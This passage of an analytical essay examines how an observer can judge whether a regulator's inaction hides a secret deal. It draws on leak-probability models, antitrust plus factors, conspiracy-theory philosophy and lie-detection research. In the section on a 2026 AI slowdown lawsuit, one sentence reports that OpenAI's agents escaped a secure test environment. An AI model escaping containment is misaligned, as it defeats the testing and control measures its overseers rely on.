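| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% | 99% |

With either of Grimes's values of p, a 20-person secret would almost certainly survive five years. An agreement over one enforcement case might need only a few officials, executives and lawyers, so on these figures the absence of a leak is weak evidence that no agreement existed. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that with Grimes's lowest p, a group of 100 would have about a 4% chance of exposure in a century.

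It is much less clear whether p is close to 4 in a million. Grimes derived that figure from three exposed secrets by assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | People counted | Years | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mass surveillance program PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
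| Misleading FBI forensic evidence | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. The counts of people who knew are also far too large. The 30,000 counted for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, p would be about 100 times higher, and a 20-person secret would have a 4% chance of coming out within five years, not 0.04%.

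Grimes deliberately chose high counts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, which was reasonable because he was arguing that very large conspiracies fail. For small groups, however, a p that is too low makes the absence of a leak look less informative than it is. The 0.04% is better treated as a cautious minimum than as a forecast.

Other errors make the estimate of p too high. Both Ross and Hagen object that the secrets that were exposed may be the badly kept ones, so p could be much lower for those that remain hidden. Hagen adds that officials deceived the Tuskegee patients from 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, not the 25 that Grimes counted from the arrival of penicillin. Using 40 years would lower p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

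Ross also doubts that a constant p, each person's yearly chance of revealing the secret, makes sense. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh, and a powerful member of the group can frighten the others into silence. The formula requires p to be independent of both time and intimidation. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one commenter called the input values "completely unsupportable" and said that without the flawed equations, only a standard probability curve remained.

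The chance that someone talks also depends on what they risk. Two people told the New York Times about the TikTok letters within weeks. A public order had already required such letters, so there was little to hide. An official who had taken part in a corrupt bargain would risk prison by talking.

A secret may survive even if someone talks. Hagen points out that an AT&T technician and two National Security Agency employees warned about mass surveillance before Edward Snowden, but had little effect because they lacked his documents. The SEC had detailed complaints about Madoff for years but did not discover the fraud. The model counts any leak as exposure, so it overstates how quickly the public would learn of a deal.

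If an observer starts with a 2% probability that a suspected 20-person deal exists, five years without a leak would barely change her estimate under either of Grimes's values. The invented value of 1 in 100 would lower it to about 0.8%. To choose a value, she would need to know how readily officials and executives reveal this kind of secret, and nobody has measured that.

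## Which evidence separates the explanations

An observer needs evidence that would look different depending on why a regulator held back. Neither the regulator's silence nor years without a leak changes the probability of a secret deal very much.

The table below lists eight things an outsider might observe. "Often" means the observation would turn up in at least half of cases if the explanation were true, "sometimes" means between a tenth and a half, and "rarely" means less than a tenth. The entries are judgments, because nobody has measured these rates.

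| Observation | Hidden agreement | Regulatory capture | Resource limits | Legal uncertainty | Agenda choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inaction toward weak and strong companies | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Inaction only toward connected companies | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| A case dropped against staff advice | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
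| A request for new powers or budget to bring such cases | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Other regulators acting on the same facts | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| A change right after a private meeting | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Records destroyed against the rules | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Records withheld | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often |

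The columns for a hidden agreement and capture differ in only two rows. Outside evidence can therefore suggest that a company influenced the regulator, but it seldom shows whether the two had a deal. Showing a deal usually requires direct evidence of a commitment, such as the TikTok letters.

Equal inaction counts somewhat against a private deal, because a promise to one company gives the regulator no reason to spare its rivals. It fits capture better, since a whole industry can win leniency at once. Resource limits only sometimes lead to equal inaction, because a short-staffed regulator may still bring cheap cases against small companies. The FTC, for example, investigated deals between large technology companies and AI startups but had not brought a case over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future*. Because that inaction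 applied to all the large companies, it gives little reason to suspect a private deal with any one of them.

The entry for a case dropped against staff advice does not include the undisclosed meeting that made the worked example so suspicious. Without that meeting, legal doubts or new priorities can easily explain the decision, as in the FTC's Google investigation and the SEC's crypto cases.

Action by another regulator is mainly evidence against legal uncertainty as the reason for non-enforcement, and only if both regulators apply similar law. The merger of the broadcaster Nexstar is a difficult example. The Justice Department ended its investigation, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the deal after granting several waivers. According to Network Law Review, a court then appeared to give the FCC's conclusions no weight and mentioned "unusual circumstances" that included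 President Trump's public encouragement. The court also stressed that the FCC does not enforce antitrust law, so the court and the FCC were partly answering different questions. Nexstar has appealed.

How strongly a private meeting suggests coordination depends on how often the regulator meets the company. If they meet every 30 days and an observer is suspicious of any decision made within 14 days after a meeting, a decision made on a random day has a 47% chance of looking suspicious. If they meet once a year, the chance is about 4%.

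### Why parallel behavior does not prove an agreement

Antitrust courts have faced a similar problem for decades. When a few companies dominate a market, each can raise its prices expecting the others to follow, so prices can rise together without any agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids only agreements. Courts must therefore distinguish cartels from rivals who are merely watching one another.

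In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp* (1986), American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of a 20-year conspiracy to drive them out of the market. The US Supreme Court held that behavior that fits lawful competition as well as it fits conspiracy does not, by itself, support an inference of conspiracy. Because the alleged scheme involved very low prices, the Court feared that mistaken findings of conspiracy would discourage companies from cutting prices (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011, *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*).

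The Court applied similar reasoning to an earlier stage of litigation in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Regional telephone companies created by the breakup of AT&T had stayed out of one another's territories. The head of one had said that competing there might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. Subscribers sued, and the Court held that their complaint should be dismissed because each company had its own reasons to behave as it did. A complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just facts consistent with one. Both sides agreed that one such fact would be a complex, unprecedented price change that several competitors made at the same time for no other apparent reason.

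The two cases set different standards for different stages of a lawsuit. Under *Twombly*, a plaintiff who wants access to the defendants' files must show a reasonable expectation of finding evidence of an agreement, but need not show that an agreement is probable. *Matsushita* governs the later decision on whether the evidence justifies a trial. Similarly, an observer of regulators can require less evidence to request records than to accuse someone.

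Kovacic and colleagues give a formula for setting such thresholds. If h₁ is the harm from wrongly finding an agreement and h₂ is the harm from missing a real one, the finding does less expected harm than the alternative when its probability is above:

h₁ / (h₁ + h₂)

If a false public accusation does four times as much harm as missing a secret deal, the observer should accuse only when she is more than 80% sure there is a deal. If a needless request for records does a twentieth as much harm as missing a deal, she should request them whenever the probability of a deal is above about 5%. The 14% she reached after the dropped case would justify the request but not the accusation.

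### Ranking the plus factors

Antitrust lawyers call evidence beyond parallel behavior a "plus factor." Courts have recognized many, including regular opportunities to communicate, contrived explanations for suspicious conduct, and actions that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. But judges seldom explain which factors matter most.

Kovacic and colleagues rank each factor by its strength, meaning its likelihood ratio. In one of their illustrations, a company tells its sales staff to put higher prices ahead of sales volume. If this happens in 15% of cartels and in one in 1,000 cases without a cartel, its strength is 150. Stable market shares might appear in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of other markets, which gives a strength of 3.3. If the initial chance of a cartel is 25%, the sales instruction raises it to 98%, while stable shares raise it to 53%.

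The sales instruction is far better evidence in this illustration, even though most cartels never give it, because honest companies almost never give it either. Kovacic and colleagues call such signs "super plus factors." An observer of regulators should likewise look for things that honest regulators almost never do, even if corrupt ones seldom do them. Destroyed records are therefore a better sign of corruption than withheld records.

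Several weaker factors can together be strong evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent factors of strength 4 make a cartel 94% probable, and so do four of strength 2. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) criticizes federal courts for examining each plus factor separately and missing the pattern. Leslie argues in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation* (2023) that no single plus factor should be essential. So an observer doesn't have to find a secret meeting if her other evidence is strong enough.

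Even odds would be much too high a starting point for most suspicions about regulators. If the observer starts at 2%, evidence of strength 10 raises the probability to only 17%, and reaching even odds would take a strength of 49. The dropped case in the worked example had a strength of about 8.

How strongly a factor suggests collusion also depends on the industry. The machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard, run day and night at a single speed, so producers' market shares stay stable without collusion. Vitamin production varies more, so stable shares are better evidence of a cartel there. Similarly, a private meeting between a regulator and a company is weak evidence of coordination if the agency talks to companies every week, but much stronger evidence if it normally communicates only in writing.

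### What carries over to regulators

Some of the cartel signs have close equivalents in AI governance. One super plus factor is a company's knowledge of a rival's confidential sales, which the rival would have had no reason to share. Similarly, a company might act as if it knows about a regulator's unannounced decision, perhaps by releasing money it had set aside for a fine. The observer would have to check that the regulator had not properly told the company the case was closed.

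Another strong sign of a cartel is a payment between rivals that serves no business purpose. The equivalent for a regulator's official might be a job or an investment in a relative's company. Such benefits are harder to interpret than payments between cartel members because former officials also get ordinary jobs, and a donor may want general goodwill rather than a particular decision.

The test of self-interest is less useful for detecting coordination among regulators than among companies. A company that passes up easy profits is behaving strangely unless it expects its rivals to do the same. But regulators have several legitimate aims, including saving money and avoiding bad precedents, so almost any decision not to enforce the law serves one of them.

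The biggest difference is that regulators have lawful reasons to meet the companies they oversee, while rivals have little innocent reason to discuss future prices. A regulator may have to hear a company's defense before imposing a fine. A company can also ask how the government would respond to a plan. The Justice Department answers such requests in public business review letters, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. In February 2026, according to ProMarket, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance for competitors that work together. A private assurance on the same subject would be a hidden agreement only if it promised not to apply the law.

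A deal with a regulator may also leave fewer traces than a cartel. Cartel members have to check that nobody is cheating, so they exchange sales figures and sometimes compensate one another. A company with a secret promise from a regulator only has to see whether the regulator brings a case. Kovacic and colleagues expect cartels to avoid conduct that courts treat as strong evidence, but think this would make them less profitable and less stable. Corrupt officials could keep a meeting off the calendar with almost no effect on their deal.

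### The lawsuit over the AI slowdown

A current lawsuit against four AI companies tests how far public behavior can support an inference of agreement. The alleged agreement is among the companies, not with a regulator, and nobody claims it was secret.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic*. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable.

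Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

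The plaintiffs treat the discussion of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is weak evidence, because a company that wanted to stay within the law would also ask for permission. Lehane's statement is much better evidence because it confirms private contact among competitors, but its importance depends on what they discussed, since sharing safety methods is very different from agreeing on release dates.

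The plaintiffs also have a useful precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a plan that restrains trade, even without an earlier agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If slowing down alone would hurt a company, several companies slowing down together would be a classic plus factor. But the same statement asked governments to support a global effort, which suggests that the signatories did not think the labs could manage one privately.

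The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported the suit. They can argue that four executives supported the same policy because they were all worried by the growing evidence that AI could evade human control. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also considers it low-risk for each lab to decide for itself whether to pause. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had announced a second pause in training after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. The escape is an obvious explanation for that pause and involves no competitor.

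The companies' best argument may be the lack of terms. Felstead points out that an effective pause would need commitments, notification, verification and consequences for breaking it, and that these features would also prove an agreement. The statements from the suit quoted in press reports set no limit on development, no start date and no penalty. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, adds that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety.

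If a court finds an agreement to restrict development, safety may not excuse it. Felstead notes that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Whether there was an agreement is therefore probably the most important question in the case. The evidence of contact is stronger than in *Twombly*, but there is little evidence that the companies committed themselves to anything.

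Officials' public statements make it unlikely that the government privately approved the slowdown, though some observers would suspect it had if federal antitrust agencies never brought their own case. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request a ruse.

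The companies made that request to both Congress and federal regulators, so meetings between them and antitrust officials in autumn 2026 are likely under every explanation. Officials might also leave the slowdown alone because they consider the law adequate. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many thought guidance such as a business review letter would be useful. State attorneys general are a partial check because federal decisions not to enforce the law do not bind them.

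### Building a comparison

Most rows of the table require a comparison group. An observer can compare companies under one regulator, regulators that oversee the same company, or one regulator's behavior before and after a suspicious event.

The observer should list every company that faces a credible report of similar conduct under the same law before checking which ones have political ties. Otherwise she is likely to remember the connected companies and forget the others. She should count only ties that existed before the regulator's decision, and compare companies of similar size facing similar charges. The comparison of inaugural donors showed why the type of case matters.

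When there are few companies, a regulator may spare every one with government ties by chance. Suppose ten AI developers face similar reports, four have ties to the government, and the regulator acts against three of the other six. A regulator choosing three at random would miss all four connected companies 17% of the time. The regulator may also have chosen one test case to settle a doubtful law before pursuing the rest.

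Comparing how different regulators respond to the same company holds the company and its conduct constant. The comparison fails if the regulators have different powers, or if one stays out because another is already handling the matter. Regulators that share information may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The observer can check whether a regulator became more lenient after a meeting, a donation or the arrival of a new director, but she also needs to know how its treatment of other companies changed over the same period. Suppose the share of reports that led to action fell from 30% to 10% for connected companies and from 30% to 15% for the rest. The connected companies' rate fell by 20 percentage points, but 15 of those match the decline for other companies, so the connections could explain only the other five. Economists call this method difference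 in differences.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspicious event. This may be false if connected companies were already becoming more careful, or if a new law applied mainly to them. A company may also start lobbying because it expects trouble, as weak banks may have done.

Kovacic and colleagues describe a similar method for prices. An economist builds a model of normal prices from a period or region presumed free of collusion, then checks whether the model can explain prices where she suspects a cartel. The method works only if the model includes every important lawful influence on prices and the chosen period or region was in fact free of collusion. A comparison of regulators has the same weakness, since industry may already have influenced the regulator during the "normal" years, or the regulator may have been unusually harsh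 then.

A list of exposed scandals cannot supply the benchmark either, because it doesn't show how often honest regulators drop cases after a meeting. Kovacic and colleagues similarly warn against measuring the strength of plus factors from prosecuted cartels, because those cases contain no information about honest companies.

### Records worth seeking

Records can show why a regulator held back, which comparisons usually cannot. The table lists the most useful kinds.

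| Record | What it could show | What finding none would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars and visitor logs | Who met whom, when, and whether rivals had similar access | Very little, because officials can use a go-between or an unrecorded call |
| Staff memos | Whether staff recommended a case and what doubts they had before the decision | Evidence against a claim of careful legal analysis, but normal if nobody took up the issue |
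| Closing letters | The official reason, which an observer can compare with the memos | Little, unless the agency normally sends them |
| Budget and staffing records | How much the agency requested and received, and which teams had vacancies | Evidence against resource limits if the agency never sought more money or staff |
| Inspector general reports | Emails and testimony that outsiders cannot get | Nothing, unless an inspector general examined the case |

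An observer should request the same records for several similar companies. Ten meetings with one developer are less suspicious if its main competitors also had ten each. She should also ask for documents from before the regulator's decision, because officials may write later ones to defend it. Staff memos are especially valuable but also especially hard to get, because US agencies can often withhold internal advice.

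She needs to distinguish between an agency that searched and found nothing, one that refused to release what it had, and one that never searched properly. A refusal, such as the one for the records of the AI testing framework, is weak evidence either way. A search that covers official email but not personal phones could easily miss a private understanding.

Even a thorough search may miss a secret deal. Price fixers usually hide their agreements with code names, secret meetings and falsified documents, as Leslie notes in *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*. Officials in a corrupt bargain would have similar reasons to avoid keeping records. Ordinary decisions usually leave more paperwork, so missing records can be stronger evidence against an ordinary decision than against a secret deal.

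Suppose an agency says it dropped a complaint because the law was unclear, but a thorough search finds no legal memo. If 80% of agencies with real legal doubts would have written one, and 30% of agencies hiding a deal would have written one as cover, the memo would be missing in 20% of cases of real doubt and 70% of cases of a hidden deal, so its absence is 3.5 times as likely under a deal. In the worked example, legal uncertainty was about 11 times as probable as a hidden agreement after six months of silence. The missing memo would reduce that ratio to about three. It would also make agenda choice more probable than legal uncertainty, because an agency that never took up the issue would have no reason to write a memo.

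## Errors made by suspicious and by trusting observers

Two observers can read the same memos and calendars and reach very different conclusions if one initially thought secret deals were common and the other thought them rare. In the worked example, changing only the starting probability moved the final probability from 4% to 67%. Philosophers have long argued about what starting probability an observer should use, and psychologists have studied why people trust too little or too much.

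### The dispute over the starting probability

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known reason for doubt. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and secretly planned it. Popper accepted that people often conspire, but he thought few conspiracies succeed, because actions in a complicated society have effects that nobody intended. He wanted social science to explain those effects, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*.

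A hiring freeze, a badly drafted clause and a change of minister can together stop a regulator's case even though nobody meant to stop it.

Charles Pigden's *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995) replies that Popper refuted a theory nobody holds, and that successful conspiracies can cause a great deal without causing everything. A coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. In 1688, English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to England, William raised an army without revealing its purpose, and James II lost his throne after his leading officers deserted him, as they had arranged in advance.

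Pigden adds that a plot can fail in the long run after succeeding at every stage that matters. A secret promise to a company might end in scandal ten years later, but the regulator would still have dropped the case.

One of Pigden's examples closely resembles a regulator's delay. When George II became king of Britain in 1727, he put off naming his chief minister. Rival politicians competed for his favor by offering him a much larger income from Parliament, and he then kept the minister he already had. Somebody close to the king, probably the queen, may have planned the delay. The king may have been undecided until somebody noticed the advantage of waiting, or he may just have been slow and lucky. Pigden treats these three explanations as about equally plausible until more evidence turns up, such as letters between the king and queen.

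Treating the three explanations as equally likely gives the plot a starting probability of one-third, which is too high. A better figure would come from how often rulers hesitate without any plan. Regulators' records provide that kind of figure, and they show that slow action is normal.

Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, argues that how often conspiracies occur is an empirical question, and that nobody knows the answer. Many writers make conspiracies look rare by definition. They leave out exposed plots because these are no longer secret, or they refuse to call an explanation a conspiracy theory once the authorities accept it. Once cases like Watergate are excluded, the remaining theories are mostly false.

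Dentith also argues that the starting probability depends on the kind of event. If 99% of people cheated on their partners, very little evidence would justify suspecting someone of cheating, but if 99% were faithful, it would take a lot. For a few events, such as the poisoning of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko with polonium, every serious explanation involves a conspiracy, but regulators' inaction often happens without a conspiracy.

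The observer needs to know how often conspiracies explain a dropped case, not just how common they are in history. Dentith and Pigden may well be right that they are common. But suppose that in a decade regulators made 500 secret deals with companies and left a million known violations alone. If each deal covered one violation, deals would explain only one in 2,000 of the violations. The kind of conspiracy matters too. Dentith cites Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, but Volkswagen deceived regulators rather than making a deal with them.

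In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999) defends doubt about conspiracy theories. But he admits that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair fit his description of a typical conspiracy theory, and that no rule separates justified theories from unjustified ones in advance. He also rejects the common objection that nobody can disprove such theories. President Nixon obstructed the Watergate investigators, so anyone who had given up at the first contrary evidence would have missed the conspiracy.

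Keeley objects that someone who believes in a conspiracy must distrust more and more people as investigations find nothing. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, some people thought that agents of the federal firearms bureau had known about the attack beforehand. The FBI and the press reported no such plot, so believers had to suppose that both were hiding it too. The supposed conspiracy grew from a few agents to an enormous group, which made it less believable.

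Bayes' rule gives the same result. In the dropped-case example, one clean report from investigators lowered the observer's probability of a hidden agreement from 14% to about 6%. Two more independent reports like that one would lower the probability to 2.6% and then 1.1%. To stay at 14%, she would have to believe that the investigators had no chance of finding a deal.

Keeley also warns against building a theory on unexplained details, because even a correct explanation will not fit every reported fact, and some reported facts are false. If the file on an honest decision contains 20 details, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking odd, about 64% of such files will contain at least one odd-looking detail.

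His argument is weaker when no one has investigated yet, as is usually the case with AI regulators. He also argues that government agencies have too many people with different aims to keep an explosive secret for long. This is persuasive for a large plot, but the exposure model suggested that a handful of people could keep a secret for years.

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, gives a newer reason for initial doubt. Events usually leave many traces, and conspirators would have to erase each one separately. Historians' accounts of real plots, such as Watergate and the 9/11 attacks, therefore rest on a mass of evidence rather than one tantalizing clue. Like Hagen, Boudry concedes that we know only of conspiracies that failed to stay secret, and adds that a crime can go undetected if nobody is motivated to investigate it.

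Boudry reserves his suspicion for theories that need extraordinarily clever conspirators and can explain away any evidence against them. Emails or testimony could support or undermine the claim that an agency head promised a friend to drop a case, so it is not such a theory. The claim that an agency fines companies to disguise its promises to them is much closer to one, because it treats the fines as part of the deception.

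Dentith and Tsapos report that most philosophers working on the subject now think people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, a view called particularism. Particularism still has critics. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any theory that has them. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) defines conspiracy theories as ones that the testimony of better-informed people undermines. This definition is hard to apply to suspicions about regulators, because the best-informed people may be the officials themselves. In that case, an inspector general who has read the files would be a better witness.

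An observer of regulators can start with a low probability of hidden coordination without settling whether plots are rare in history. She needs to assume only that ordinary inaction is very common. But she should not start at zero, because then no evidence could change her mind, not even a signed promise. Pigden, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, calls a policy of never believing conspiracy theories a political disaster.

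### Seeing a deal that isn't there

Some people may be too suspicious because they assume ambiguous acts are deliberate. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) tested whether such people are also more likely to believe in conspiracies. In one study, psychology students read 12 sentences such as "She kicked the dog," wrote down what they pictured, and marked each act as deliberate or accidental. They also rated 15 general statements about secret plots.

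The 86 students in the final analysis saw intention in about 7.5 of the 12 sentences on average. Those who saw it more often tended to believe slightly more in conspiracies. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.41.

Another study of 86 people found a similarly weak link. A tendency to attribute human feelings to animals and objects, such as television sets, predicted belief in conspiracies much better. Brotherton and French point out that believing in conspiracies might lead people to see intention elsewhere, rather than result from it. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a paper on delusions and conspiracy theories, adds that not all studies find a link between believing in conspiracies and seeing intention.

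The evidence that suspicious people read too much intention into events is thin, and it comes mostly from students judging imaginary scenes, not from people who follow regulators for a living. Still, an observer who reads that an agency "let the deadline pass" should notice that the phrase fits a decision and an oversight equally well.

Suspicious observers can also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, it cannot be more probable that an agency dropped a case because its head had promised to do so than that it dropped the case for any reason. Brotherton and French, in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more errors of this kind, whether the problems concerned conspiracies, the paranormal or neutral subjects.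 A second study with new participants found the same link.

PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction fallacy* (2021) describes a later study that linked conjunction errors to subjects that matter to a person's worldview. If that is right, a careful analyst could reason well about budgets and still commit the fallacy when judging a company she distrusts.

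The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story of corruption more convincing than it should be, because each added detail makes the story sound more complete but lowers the probability that all of it is true. Suppose a story includes a private meeting, a promise made there, an order to staff and a false explanation afterward. If each step has a 70% probability given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of only 24%.

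People can also become too suspicious because they seldom find out when their distrust was mistaken. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested this with an economic game, which the Association for Psychological Science describes. In such games, a player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a stranger, who receives a larger amount and either shares it or keeps it all. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one. Overall, they underestimated how trustworthy these people were, even when paid to guess accurately.

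Participants who learned how everyone in the videos had behaved, including the people they had not trusted, became less cynical than participants who received no feedback or learned only about the people they had trusted.

Excessive distrust lasts longer than excessive trust. Suppose 80% of strangers would share the money, and a player hands it over only if she thinks the chance of this is at least 50%. If she thinks only 40% would share, she never plays and so never learns that she is wrong. If she thinks everyone would share, she plays, loses money about a fifth of the time, and corrects her estimate.

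The distrust may have another cause. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* notes that some researchers think people underestimate others because this protects them from serious mistakes.

News about regulators gives similarly one-sided feedback. Journalists report on the dropped case that turned out to be corrupt, but hardly ever on the hundreds that officials dropped for good reasons. Excessive trust in regulators can also last, because an observer may never learn about a secret deal, whereas a player who trusts a stranger soon finds out whether the stranger shares the money.

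### Missing a deal that is there

In his truth-default theory, set out in 2014, the American communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is a lie. They become suspicious only when prompted by something such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with known facts. Levine thinks believing by default serves people well because most statements are honest. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) found that 60% said they had told no lies in the past day, while 5% of respondents told almost half of all the lies reported.

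This habit often makes people miss lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

These figures also imply that a hunch that someone is lying is weak evidence. If people correctly call 47% of lies dishonest and wrongly say the same of 39% of true statements, they are only about 1.2 times as likely to suspect a liar as an honest speaker. An observer who gives a secret deal a 2% probability, then watches an official deny it and thinks he is lying, should raise that probability to about 2.4%. That is less than one decibel of evidence, below I. J. Good's threshold for a noticeable difference.

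Accuracy also depends on how often people lie. If only 3% of statements were lies, judges with the average rates Bond and DePaulo found would be right 61% of the time, and someone who believed everything would be right 97% of the time. When Levine and his colleagues varied the share of honest statements that people judged in a 2006 experiment, accuracy rose with that share in a nearly straight line.

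Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical* reports that cynics are worse than other people at identifying liars, although 85% of people would choose a cynic for the job.

Habitually believing people is riskier with officials under suspicion, because an official who has made a secret promise has a strong reason to lie about it. An observer should not assume that he lies only as often as people do in everyday conversation. Levine and his colleagues also found that people usually discover lies through other people or physical evidence, often long afterward, rather than from the liar's manner. This fits the Madoff case, in which SEC staff never checked his trades with an outside party.

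### How scoring treats the two kinds of observer

A fair comparison of suspicious and trusting observers needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens in a share p of cases and the forecaster always gives it a probability f, the expected score is:

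p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

Suppose hidden agreements explain 3% of cases of non-enforcement. A suspicious observer who always puts the probability of a hidden agreement at 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.03 × 0.36 + 0.97 × 0.16 = 0.166. An alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores.

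| Probability given in every case | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.166 | 0.523 |
| 3% | 0.029 | 0.135 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.148 |
| 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| 0% | 0.030 | Infinite |

The trusting observer who always says 0% gets a nearly perfect Brier score, even though she misses all 30 real deals in every 1,000 cases. The suspicious observer scores more than five times worse. Under the logarithmic score, the trusting observer's penalty is infinite because she gave a probability of zero to something that happened. An infinite penalty seems right for someone whom no evidence could persuade, but she could avoid most of it by saying 0.1% instead.

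The observer who gives every case a 3% probability has the best scores in the table, but she is no better than the others at telling which cases involve a deal. Suppose a more skilled observer gives 20% to the 100 most suspicious cases and about 1% to the other 900, and 20 of the 30 deals are in the first group. Her Brier score would be 0.026 and her logarithmic score 0.105, both better than any in the table. She would need evidence that helps distinguish cases with deals from cases without them, such as staff memos or comparisons with other companies.

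Undiscovered deals make the trusting observer look more accurate than they are. If investigators find only a third of the deals and everyone counts the rest as honest decisions, the apparent rate falls from 3% to 1%. The observer who always says 0% would then get a Brier score of 0.0100, slightly better than the 0.0103 of the observer who gave the true rate.

Small samples also favor the trusting observer. Even if investigators discovered every deal, there would be a 54% chance of finding none in 20 cases (0.97^20), and an observer who said 0% would then get a perfect score. The chance of finding none in 50 cases would still be 22%.

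### When to accuse and when to ask for records

A probability does not settle what an observer should do, because the possible mistakes have different costs. Kovacic and colleagues' formula for such thresholds applies here too. If C1 is the cost of acting when there was no deal and C2 the cost of failing to act when there was one, she should act when the probability of a deal is greater than:

C1 / (C1 + C2)

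If a false accusation does 10 units of harm and a missed deal does 30, the observer should make an accusation only when the probability of a deal is above 25%. If a needless request for records does 1 unit of harm, she should make the request when the probability is above about 3%. The 14% probability after the dropped case is again high enough only for the request, and the 2.1% probability after six months of silence is too low for either.

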